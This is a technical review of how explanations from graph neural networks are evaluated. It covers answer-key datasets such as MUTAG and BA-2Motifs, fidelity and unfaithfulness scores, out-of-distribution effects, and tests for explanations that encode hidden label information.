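In MUTAG, 125 of the 188 molecules are mutagenic, so π is about 66%. If every molecule has a nitro group, a = b = 1 and the formula returns the base rate of 66%. Even if a tenth of the non-mutagenic molecules lacked the group, the figure would rise only to 69%.

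A network that relied only on the presence of a nitro group would be right about 66% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both the plain GIN and ProtGNN with a GIN encoder exceeded 90% accuracy, so these networks must use something else, perhaps the number of nitro groups or the rings around them.

This changes how to read the disagreement over ProtGNN's prototypes. A typical non-mutagenic molecule in MUTAG would contain a nitro group, yet Liu et al. criticize PGIB for including one in its prototype for the non-mutagenic class. Liu et al. and Seo et al. also fault ProtGNN for leaving the nitro group out. On this dataset, a prototype showing only the ring system could be more informative, but it would score zero if the ground truth were the nitro group.

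Nitro groups may still cause mutagenicity, as chemists believe. A cause that all the molecules share can be necessary for the effect without helping a classifier distinguish mutagenic molecules from the others.

Larger collections with more varied molecules may not have this problem. In the Mutagenicity dataset, a nitro group is informative to the extent that it is more common among mutagens. Agarwal and colleagues use a third dataset, with 1,768 molecules, which they also call MUTAG. Their key counts a carbon ring with either a nitro group or an amino group (NH₂) as correct, so an explanation that highlights an amino group can be right under their key but wrong under one that includes only nitro groups. A score "on MUTAG" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of molecules and the key.

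Using more molecules doesn't remove all doubt about whether a known pattern, such as the nitro group, is the correct explanation. The labels come from laboratory tests, and Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, note that such labels may depend on subtler factors. Before treating a pattern as the correct explanation, researchers should at least count how often it occurs in each class, which takes a few lines of code.

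### Why a network may ignore the key

Even if the known structure fully explains the labels, the network may not use it to make predictions. *Zorro* (2021) says that collecting the true explanation of a trained model's prediction is impossible, and compares it to asking the model what it was thinking. In BA-2Motifs, each graph has 25 nodes and contains either a house, which has six edges, or a five-node ring, which has five. Graphs with a house have 26 edges in total and graphs with a ring have 25, so the average number of connections per node is 2.08 in one class and 2.00 in the other. A network can classify every graph correctly from this average without recognising either shape.

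In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of GNN on BA-2Motifs: a GIN, a graph convolution model (GC), and a graph echo state network (GESN), whose message-passing weights keep their initial values. All three reached perfect accuracy. They then applied two post-hoc methods, integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), and computed the ROC-AUC of the node scores, first against the planted motif and then against the nodes with more than three connections.

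| Network | Integrated gradients, motif | Integrated gradients, well-connected nodes | CAM, motif | CAM, well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

The GESN's explanations score only moderately against the motif but perfectly against the second key, which suggests that the network uses the number of connections and that both methods identified this correctly. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GIN and GC learned the motif. The scores support this for GIN, but GC's explanations match the well-connected nodes better than the motif under both methods, so GC may also use the number of connections.

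The GESN result shows that an explanation can be faithful even when it doesn't match the known structure. For example, ProtGNN has perfect accuracy on BA-2Motifs but an overlap of only 0.33. Its explanations could be faithful to a network that uses another rule, or they could be bad explanations of a network that uses the motif.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer had warned of this problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), and Chaszczewicz summarises their objections in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). One objection is that a network may have a default answer. For example, it might recognise houses and treat everything else as a ring. A faithful explanation could not then highlight the ring, because the network never uses it.

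Another objection is that part of a motif may be enough to predict the class. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports this on BA-Shape, where the ground-truth explanation is the five-node house. For several types of node, a square or a triangle predicts the class nearly as well as the whole house. An explanation that shows only the triangle's three nodes has a Jaccard index of 3/5 = 0.6, even if the network uses exactly those three nodes. The paper proposes using the most compact motif that predicts the class as the ground truth. This removes unnecessary nodes, but even a minimal subgraph that determines the class may not be what a particular network uses.

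Faber and colleagues also point out that an inaccurate network may not have learned the pattern at all, in which case the explanation method would get a low score for the network's failure. Christiansen and colleagues found that ProtGNN had 51% accuracy on BA-2Motifs, so comparing its explanations with the planted shapes would reveal little about the quality of its prototypes.

Conversely, an explanation can score well even if it has nothing to do with the neural network. In many synthetic datasets, the motif lies close to the node whose class the network predicts, so highlighting that node's neighbours scores well. *GraphFramEx*, a framework for comparing explanation methods, tested personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the chosen node visits them. This method did best on the synthetic benchmarks, even though it uses only the graph and no information from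 the neural network.

However, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) supports using an answer key to choose between explanation methods, at least on datasets like the two synthetic ones and one molecular one it tested. Methods that scored well against the key also tended to score well on a measure of how predictions change when one removes or keeps the highlighted part. This doesn't show that any single explanation is correct, and the PageRank result shows why every comparison needs a baseline that ignores the network.

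### Datasets with fewer shortcuts

BA-2Motifs improved on datasets that contrast a motif with its absence, because each of its classes has its own shape. BAMultiShapes, which Azzolin, Longa and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a harder rule. Graphs with exactly two of three shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel) form one class, and graphs with none, one or all three form the other, so recognising a single shape is not enough to classify a graph.

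A more complex rule can still leave a shortcut. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda also tested a dataset in which one class has both a grid and a house and the other has only one of them. The average number of connections still separated the classes perfectly: it was at most 2.30 in one and at least 2.34 in the other. In a fourth dataset, the colour of the house determined the label. The averages in both classes ran from 2.03 to 2.35, so the shortcut was gone, and all three networks scored at least 0.947 against the key with integrated gradients and CAM. Checking whether simple counts can predict the label takes little effort, and makers of new datasets should do it routinely.

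Agarwal and colleagues built ShapeGGen, which generates graphs of many sizes and structures, each with a key to the correct explanation. They designed it to avoid the pitfalls Faber and colleagues described, including redundant motifs and keys that a trivial method can find. No explanation method did well on every measure. SubgraphX, which searches for influential subgraphs, had the best average on the generated datasets. Methods did much worse with larger motifs. Unfaithfulness scores were about 60% lower when the motif was a triangle than when it was a house. A good score on a small motif may therefore not carry over to a larger structure such as a fused ring system.

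Real molecules can also supply the patterns. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, start from ordinary molecular datasets and colour each atom by element, then repeatedly recolour every atom according to its neighbours' colours. Two atoms with the same colour after several rounds have surroundings that a standard GNN can't tell apart. Their method finds colours that separate the classes within a subset of the molecules, keeps that subset, and uses the surroundings of the matching atoms as the ground-truth explanation. The first release has 15 datasets, and the code can produce more than 2,000 others.

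This procedure would reject a nitro group that occurs in both classes, and it selects only patterns that a GNN can learn. But another pattern may separate the same molecules equally well, and the network may use that one instead.

One way to deal with this is to check that the network uses the pattern before scoring any explanations. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, does this with Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. It adds ten false links from each paper that a GNN misclassifies to training papers of its true class, then retrains the GNN. After retraining, a GCN classified 79 of 88 such papers correctly, which is good evidence that the links changed the decision. *BAGEL* then tests whether explanations for these papers find the false links. GNNExplainer's 20 highest-ranked nodes included 84% of the falsely linked papers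 on average, compared with 46% for plain gradients.

A similar test would suit ProtGNN. One could attach a rare harmless fragment to molecules that the model misclassifies, make the fragment predictive in the training data, and check whether a prototype starts to show the fragment once the predictions change.

### Seven chemical rules

B-XAIC, a benchmark by Proszewska and colleagues, computes its labels from explicit rules rather than using uncertain laboratory labels, so the atoms that determine each label are known. It contains 50,000 real molecules from the ChEMBL database, averaging about 35 atoms each. Three tasks are to predict whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen. The other four are to predict whether it contains an indole (two fused rings), one of 480 patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening (PAINS), more than four rings, or a ring of more than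 six atoms.

The strongest network, a GIN, had a weighted F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 92% on every task. To check whether it used the right atoms, Proszewska and colleagues replaced the atoms in the key with carbon. The F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron, from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, and from 94.0% to 39.6% for PAINS. The network depends heavily on the key for the simpler tasks, but it may also use other features for PAINS.

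The benchmark also tests explanations for molecules that lack the pattern. In a molecule without boron, for example, every atom matters equally to the answer "no boron", so a good method should give no atom an unusually high or low score. The method succeeds on a molecule if none of the atom scores is an outlier, meaning that it lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. For molecules that contain the pattern, the benchmark uses ROC-AUC. The table gives averages over the tasks for the GIN.

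| Explanation method | No false highlight | ROC-AUC when the pattern is present |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The methods that are best at finding patterns also highlight atoms most often in molecules that have no pattern. A study that tested only molecules with the pattern would rank guided backpropagation first and fail to detect these false highlights. ProtGNN+ could have the same weakness, because its sampler always returns a best match, even when the molecule lacks the pattern. In the boron task, 97.8% of the molecules contain no boron.

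Low scores can still be due to the network rather than the explanation method. For some small molecules, Proszewska and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for the GIN. An atom's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that atom is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the atoms. On some PAINS molecules, these values had a ROC-AUC of only 0.10, so atoms outside the pattern usually had higher values than those inside it. Approximation error can't explain this result because the values are exact, though computing them does involve running the network on many unnatural fragments.

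In the B-XAIC benchmark, ProtGNN with a GIN encoder did nearly as well as the plain GIN at finding phosphorus (a weighted F1 of 99.8%) but much worse at counting rings (83.5% against 99.6%). Proszewska and colleagues attribute the weaker ring counting to ProtGNN being unable to highlight separate fragments of a molecule. They explained ProtGNN with the same outside methods as the other networks and did not score its prototypes, so B-XAIC does not yet show whether a ProtGNN trained to find boron has a prototype containing boron.

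ProtGNN with a GCN encoder, explained by PGMExplainer, has the highest average explanation score in the benchmark, 0.89. On PAINS, that network was right 67.1% of the time, the same as always answering "no". An average over seven tasks can therefore be high even when the network has learned nothing useful about one of them.

### Words that people marked

For text, the closest thing to an answer key is a set of words that people marked as the reasons for their label. Graph-SST2 has no such markings, but BAGEL uses 2,000 film reviews in which annotators marked the passages that justify calling the review positive or negative. Rathee and colleagues turn each review into a graph with a node for every word, leaving out common words such as "the", and link words that fall within the same window of three consecutive words. They use GloVe word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence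 and so don't carry hidden context as BERT's vectors do.

The reviews have about 500 nodes on average, and the marked passages about 165 words. The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would give roughly 165/500 = 0.33. Most combinations of network and explanation method scored between 0.37 and 0.46, only a little better than random. CAM with a GCN reached 0.54, although the GCN classified 85% of the reviews correctly.

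A method called GradCAM had clearly the highest area, 0.67 with all four networks, but its F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.35 were the lowest or tied for the lowest with each network. The identical areas are also suspicious, because a common way of computing the area would return (1 + 0.33)/2 ≈ 0.67 for a method that gave every word the same score. Ties may therefore explain the result, at least in part, although GradCAM also did well in BAGEL's removal tests, which is hard to explain if its scores were tied in every review.

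Rathee and colleagues call this comparison "plausibility" and argue against calling it "accuracy", because a network can agree with people without reasoning as they do. A classifier might do well by counting words like "dull" and "superb", even if the annotators marked whole sentences of argument.

BAGEL covers only post-hoc methods, but one could score the words that ProtGNN+ highlights in the same way. ProtGNN+ has a limit of ten edges, which can connect at most 20 words, about an eighth of an average marked passage, so it would do badly on any measure that rewards finding the whole passage. A fairer measure would be the share of its highlighted words that the annotators also marked, compared with the share for random connected subgraphs of the same size.

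## Removing or keeping the highlighted part

A network may ignore the atoms or words that people marked, so an explanation that matches them is only indirect evidence of what the network uses. A more direct test is to delete either the highlighted part of a molecule or everything else, and check whether the prediction changes. Christiansen and colleagues did this for ProtGNN. On MUTAG, its explanations did better than random fragments of the same size. On BBBP, they did better when only the highlighted part was kept, but not when it was removed. The reliability of these results depends on how the network handles molecules with missing atoms, which look unlike anything in its training data.

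### Three scores for one molecule

Suppose a network gives a mutagenic molecule a 90% probability of being mutagenic, and the explanation highlights a nitro group and part of a ring. The probability falls to 70% when the network receives only the highlighted part, and to 40% when it receives the molecule without that part.

The necessity score, Fid+, is the drop after removing the highlighted part, which is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The sufficiency score, Fid-, is the drop after keeping only the highlighted part, which is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid-.

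Christiansen and colleagues count changed labels instead of changes in probability:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=\big|\mathbb{1}\{\hat y=y\}-\mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{C}=y\}\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-=\big|\mathbb{1}\{\hat y=y\}-\mathbb{1}\{\hat y^{E}=y\}\big| .$$

Here y is the true label, ŷ is the prediction for the whole graph, ŷ^E is the prediction from the explanation alone, and ŷ^C is the prediction from the rest of the graph. The symbol 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, 40% changes the prediction to "not mutagenic", so Fid+ is 1. 70% leaves the prediction unchanged, so Fid- is 0. With two classes, the average over a test set is the share of graphs whose predicted label changed.

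Their third score, unfaithfulness, compares the full set of class probabilities through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that t-SNE also uses:

$$\mathrm{Unf}=1-\exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\Vert\,p_E)\big).$$

The probabilities are p_G for the whole graph and p_E for the explanation alone. In the example, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116, so the unfaithfulness is about 0.11. A score of 0 means the explanation alone gives the same probabilities as the whole molecule. Like Fid-, the score measures sufficiency, but it also reflects changes in probability too small to flip a label.

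### Papers that swap the names

The definitions above are the usual ones, also given in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022). But *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) prints the formulas swapped, so Fid+ comes from keeping the important part and Fid- from removing it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Fidelity+ means adding features to an empty input, most important first, and Fidelity- means removing edges in order of importance.

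Mixing up Fid+ and Fid- can reverse the conclusion. On MUTAG, Christiansen and colleagues measured a Fid+ of 0.34 and a Fid- of 0.10 for ProtGNN, against 0.20 and 0.18 for random fragments. The two scores are commonly combined into the characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-. Computed from these averages, it is 0.49 for ProtGNN and 0.32 for the random fragments. With Fid+ and Fid- swapped, it would be 0.17 for ProtGNN and 0.29 for the random fragments, so ProtGNN would look worse than the random baseline.

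"Unfaithfulness" is also ambiguous. To measure it, Agarwal and colleagues set the features of irrelevant nodes to zero, while Christiansen and colleagues delete the nodes and edges as well. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) use the word for the squared error in predicting how the output responds to small changes in the input.

These choices affect the results. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) scored the sufficiency of three models' explanations on a synthetic dataset, altering the rest of each graph in two ways. One only deleted random edges, while the other could also swap in the corresponding part of another graph. GSAT, a model that learns which edges to keep, ranked first with deletion alone and second when swaps were allowed. A fidelity score is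 therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it gives both the formula and how it altered the graphs.

### Four models against random fragments

Christiansen and colleagues tested ProtGNN, GISST, and two versions of PIGNN, called PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T. The two versions build on different image models, and the one behind PIGNN+T is designed to make its prototypes represent separate concepts. GISST has no prototypes. It learns an importance score for every edge, with a penalty that keeps most scores low, and uses the highest-scoring edges as its explanation.

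They trained each model five times on each of four datasets, with 10% of the graphs held out for testing. For every explanation, they drew a random subgraph of the same size and computed the same scores for it. The table gives averages over the five runs, with the score for the model's explanation before the slash and the random subgraph's score after it.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Fid- (lower is better) | Fid+ (higher is better) |
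|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | GISST | 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+T | 0.86 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 0.85 | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG | GISST | 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+P | 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
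| MUTAG | PIGNN+T | 0.84 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| BA-2Motifs | GISST | 0.98 | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+P | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+T | 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| BA-2Motifs | ProtGNN | 0.51 | – | – | – |
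| BAMultiShapes | GISST | 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.39 |
| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+P | 0.96 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+T | 0.92 | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| BAMultiShapes | ProtGNN | 0.64 | – | – | – |

ProtGNN has no scores on the two synthetic datasets because it tended to predict the same class for most graphs. A network that always predicts the same class gets a Fid- of 0, the ideal score, no matter which part of the graph it highlights.

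The explanations beat the random baseline in 27 of the 42 comparisons, tied in five and lost in ten. They did best on Fid-, winning 11 of 14 comparisons, and worst on Fid+, winning seven. The models are therefore better at finding sufficient parts than necessary ones. The paper's text states the reverse, but by its own definition a low Fid- indicates sufficiency. GISST did worse than random on all three scores on BBBP, where its unfaithfulness was almost 50% higher than that of random fragments.

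ProtGNN's unfaithfulness score on MUTAG was 0.00, which is perfect and the best in the table, but the baseline of random fragments also scored 0.00. The score is therefore no evidence that the atoms ProtGNN highlighted explain its predictions better than random fragments do.

The unfaithfulness of 0.00 is also odd, because 10% of the predicted labels changed. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the class probabilities hardly moved and that rounding hid the change. That would require ProtGNN to have been nearly undecided about most of the molecules whose labels changed. If the probability of the originally predicted class drops from 58% to 42%, unfaithfulness is about 0.05. If a tenth of the molecules scored that much, the average would be about 0.005, the most that could still round to 0.00.

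ProtGNN's explanations do better than the baseline on the other two MUTAG scores. Each run has only about 19 test molecules, so the gap of 0.14 in Fid+ corresponds to fewer than three molecules per run. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.05 for both the explanations and the baseline, so the gap is about four standard errors if the runs are independent. The gap in Fid- is about two standard errors.

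On BBBP, ProtGNN clearly beat the baseline on Fid- but not on Fid+. Removing the highlighted atoms changed the predicted label for 21% of molecules, and removing random ones changed it for 20%. Fid+ is probably the harder test for ProtGNN. ProtGNN's explanation is the part of the molecule that most resembles a prototype. If that prototype belongs to the predicted class, the part on its own will also resemble it and the network will tend to repeat its prediction, so a low Fid- is partly a result of how ProtGNN selects the part.

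PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs is the clearest failure, because the network relied mostly on parts of the graph outside the highlighted part. It classified every graph correctly, but removing the explanation changed only 1% of the predicted labels, compared with 50% for random removal. Keeping only the explanation changed 59%.

### Graphs unlike any in training

On BAMultiShapes, PIGNN+P changed its label for 54% of graphs whether it was given the explanation, the rest of the graph or a random piece, with almost no variation between runs. The simplest reason would be that the network gave every partial graph the same label. The label would then change for exactly the graphs that the network had originally put in the other class, and the scores would contain no information about the explanation. PIGNN+T's Fid+ of 0.56 on this dataset, the second highest for any prototype model in the table, equals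 its random baseline and may have the same cause.

This is an extreme case of the main objection to fidelity scores, that a cut graph is an out-of-distribution input. A network learns from whole molecules, so its accuracy on them doesn't guarantee how it will treat a fragment. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) give the example of the nitro group, which has two bonds, far fewer than any molecule in MUTAG. If the prediction changes when only the nitro group remains, the cause may be the missing evidence or just the unfamiliar size.

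In Christiansen and colleagues' synthetic graphs, each node's initial features are its number of edges and number of triangles. Unless the program recomputes these after removing part of the graph, a node with one edge left can still have a feature value of four edges, a mismatch that never occurs in training.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) tested the objection by scoring explanations of known quality: the planted or annotated motif ("truth"), its opposite ("inverse") and random edges. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the average Fid-, so higher is better. The truth scored only about 0.5 on all but one dataset with a known motif. Random edges scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and the inverse did best by far on a set of handwritten digits. Rankings also depended on whether the researchers deleted edges or set their weights to zero.

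The metric may be right in some of these cases, because a network may really ignore the motif. Amara and colleagues make the same point, and say that the distribution problem makes it impossible to tell whether the metric is wrong or the network ignores the motif. They also show t-SNE and UMAP plots in which the explanations of toxic molecules lie closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones, but distances on such plots are only weak evidence.

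A random baseline helps because random fragments are also out of distribution, so any effect of small size alone applies to them as well as to the explanation. But the two may be out of distribution to different degrees. A connected piece of a ring resembles a small molecule more than a scatter of unconnected atoms does, so an explanation could beat the baseline just because it is connected. Random connected subgraphs of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

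### Retraining on the cut graphs

GInX-Eval deals with the problem by fine-tuning the network on the reduced training graphs before testing it. It removes the top 10% of edges, as ranked by an explanation method, from all training and test graphs, then fine-tunes the network and measures its test accuracy. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. The GInX score is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means that the removed edges held information the network could not recover from the rest.

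With fine-tuning, accuracy on a synthetic dataset where each graph contains a house or a grid fell sharply at 10% removal, once the true edges were gone. It started falling after 20% with random removal, and didn't fall with the inverse, where the missing edges were irrelevant. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell in all three cases, and it also fell on MUTAG with the inverse. This is good evidence that some of the changes measured by ordinary fidelity scores come from the removal itself.

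Amara and colleagues then tested 12 explanation methods, though not ProtGNN. GradCAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer did no better than random edges. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did better, whereas the ordinary faithfulness score had ranked them below the other five.

On all datasets but one, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the true ones, probably because informative edges are correlated and losing a few is enough. This weakens these conclusions, since a method that scores about the same as random on such a test gives little evidence that it missed the true edges. The test is especially insensitive on MUTAG, where a fine-tuned network still reached 85% accuracy with half the edges removed at random.

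Retraining also changes what the score measures. Suppose the original network recognises mutagens by their nitro groups, but the number of rings predicts the label equally well. Once the nitro groups are removed, the network can learn to use the number of rings during fine-tuning, and its accuracy stays the same. The GInX score would then suggest that the nitro group is uninformative, although the original network depended on it. Another error is possible if a method removes different shapes from the two classes, because the network can then learn to predict the label from the gaps. GInX-Eval therefore measures the information in the data more than the behaviour of one trained network, so it is better suited to checking an annotated motif than a prototype.

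### Deleting a few edges at a time

Zheng and colleagues keep the original network and delete fewer edges. Their robust version of Fid+ deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10%, repeats this 50 times and averages the drop in the predicted probability. The robust Fid- keeps the whole explanation and deletes each of the other edges with a probability of 10%. Most of the resulting graphs are similar to the originals. Raising the deletion probabilities to 100% gives the ordinary scores. Lowering them to 0 removes the distribution problem, but the scores are then always 0 because no edges are deleted.

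To compare the versions, they damaged the known motif step by step, removing some of its edges and adding others, and checked whether each score got worse as the explanation moved further from the motif. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and this distance. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid-. Tree-Grid is a synthetic node classification task.

| Network and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
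|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The ordinary scores worked well on MUTAG with a GIN encoder but were almost useless with a GCN, where Fid- had the wrong sign. ProtGNN's default encoder is a GCN, so Christiansen and colleagues' scores on MUTAG may be less reliable than their small standard deviations suggest.

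On Tree-Grid with a GIN, every score ranked the explanations in reverse order of quality. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the network generalising poorly on that task, which removing less of the graph can't fix.

The perfect correlations are also less impressive than they look, because each one ranks only six levels of damage, using scores averaged over many samples. A tiny but consistent effect is enough to produce one. On MUTAG the motif is the nitro group, so the test relies on the assumption that the network should use it. The robust scores are also small. If an explanation consists of a nitro group's two bonds, both remain in 81% of the samples, so the average drop in probability can't exceed 0.19. These scores are better for ranking explanations than for judging a single one.

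Neither version penalises an explanation for being too large. Highlighting the whole graph gives a perfect Fid-, and removing all of it usually gives a high Fid+. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that ordinary and robust Fid+ do not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation includes. With a 10% deletion rate, a relevant edge is deleted in 10% of samples whether the explanation has two edges or 20.

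They suggest deleting a fixed number of edges instead. Deleting one edge has a 50% chance of removing the one relevant edge from an explanation of two edges, and a 5% chance in an explanation of 20. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21 on a scale of 100, while their own score fell from 54 to 34. A random baseline of equal size also partly corrects for this problem, because the baseline grows with the explanation.

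### When one reason is enough but not necessary

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that a trivial explanation can be a correct reason for a prediction and still have a faithfulness of zero. The paper defines a trivial explanation as the smallest subgraph that, on its own, gets the same label from the classifier as the whole graph.

The example in the proof is a classifier that answers yes if a graph has at least one edge. For a triangle, any single edge is a trivial explanation, because that edge alone is enough for a yes. But deleting it leaves two others, so the answer is still yes. The paper defines the degrees of sufficiency and necessity as

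$$\mathrm{Suf}=\exp(-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]),\qquad \mathrm{Nec}=1-\exp(-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]),$$

where Δ is 1 if an alteration changes the label and 0 if it doesn't. For Suf the alterations are to the rest of the graph, and for Nec they are to the explanation. In the triangle, Δ is always 0, so Suf is 1 and Nec is 0. Overall faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0 whenever either one is 0.

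Molecules can have the same redundancy. If a network calls any molecule with a nitro group mutagenic, and a molecule has two, highlighting one of them gives a perfect Fid- of 0 but the worst possible Fid+, also 0. A necessary explanation would have to include atoms from both groups. ProtGNN's drawings have about five atoms, too few for two whole nitro groups, so a low Fid+ may reflect a molecule with several copies of the same feature rather than a bad explanation. Comparing Fid+ between molecules with one nitro group and molecules with two would show how much this matters.

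Trivial explanations can also be identical for different rules. For example, a classifier that answers yes only if every node has an edge has the same trivial explanations as the classifier above, single edges, on every graph where both answer yes. A user who saw only these explanations could not tell the two rules apart. The paper proves that GISST, GSAT and similar models are trained towards trivial explanations, assuming perfect accuracy and an all-or-nothing choice of edges. The proof doesn't cover ProtGNN's losses. Trivial explanations are still useful if the task is to detect a motif, because they guarantee the prediction whatever surrounds them.

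### Explanations that carry a hidden message

Redundancy produces low scores for reasonable explanations. High scores for bad explanations are more worrying, and *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) shows how they can arise in models that select a subgraph and then classify from it. Azzolin and colleagues describe graphs of red and blue nodes, labelled by which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selecting part of the model can count the colours, then pass on the violet node if blue is more common and the green one otherwise. The classifying part only has to recognise green or violet. The model classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation is a node that every graph contains regardless of its label.

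They deliberately trained three models to do this, on the coloured graphs and on real data. On MUTAG, GSAT's accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%. Since these explanations were unfaithful by design, a good metric should reject all of them. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each metric rejected, as a range over the three models. SST2P is a version of Graph-SST2 with exactly one comma and one full stop in every sentence.

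| Dataset | Fid- | Fid+ | Robust Fid- | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| SST2P | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

On MUTAG, at least 95% of them passed Fid+. The selected atoms are necessary, because deleting them destroys the message to the classifier, but they don't show what the message is based on. A high Fid+ therefore doesn't prove that the model's prediction is based on evidence in the highlighted part.

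The authors' own metric, the extension sufficiency test (EST), keeps the explanation, adds back different portions of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. In the green node example, adding enough blue nodes changes the prediction. With 50 attempts per graph, EST missed about half the bad explanations on two datasets, though it caught more when given more attempts. It may also reject good explanations, because some of the partial graphs are out of distribution. The authors accept this because they consider rejecting a good explanation less harmful than trusting a bad one.

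Such explanations can appear without anyone planting them. When models were trained normally but pushed strongly towards small explanations, EST rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations on MUTAG and 75% of those from another model, SMGNN. Both models often highlighted single atoms that carry little information about the class. On SST2P, a model called DIR highlighted punctuation and common words while classifying 82.5% of sentences correctly. SMGNN mostly highlighted emotional words on the same data, and EST rejected only 4% of its explanations. EST rejected none of GSAT's, but only because GSAT highlighted the entire sentence.

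Azzolin and colleagues did not test ProtGNN. Plain ProtGNN classifies from the whole graph, so it has no component that could encode the label in its choice of which part to keep. ProtGNN+ has a sampler that makes this choice using node embeddings that already contain information from neighbouring atoms. But the sampler learns to find the closest match to each prototype, whatever the class, so training is less likely to make it encode the label. Running EST on ProtGNN+ would show whether this prevents the problem in practice.

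### Explaining the explanation

Another check is to give a model its own explanation as input and see whether it selects the same part again. If the highlighted nitro group were all that mattered, the model should still highlight it after the rest of the molecule is removed. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) connects this consistency to faithfulness and shows that models can be trained for it.

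Many models fail the check. In a follow-up paper, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (May 2026), Tai, Liu and colleagues trace the failures to message passing. A model computes an edge's importance from the embeddings of the two nodes it connects, which depend on those nodes' neighbours. When the first explanation weakens or removes some neighbours, the embeddings change, and the importance scores can change too.

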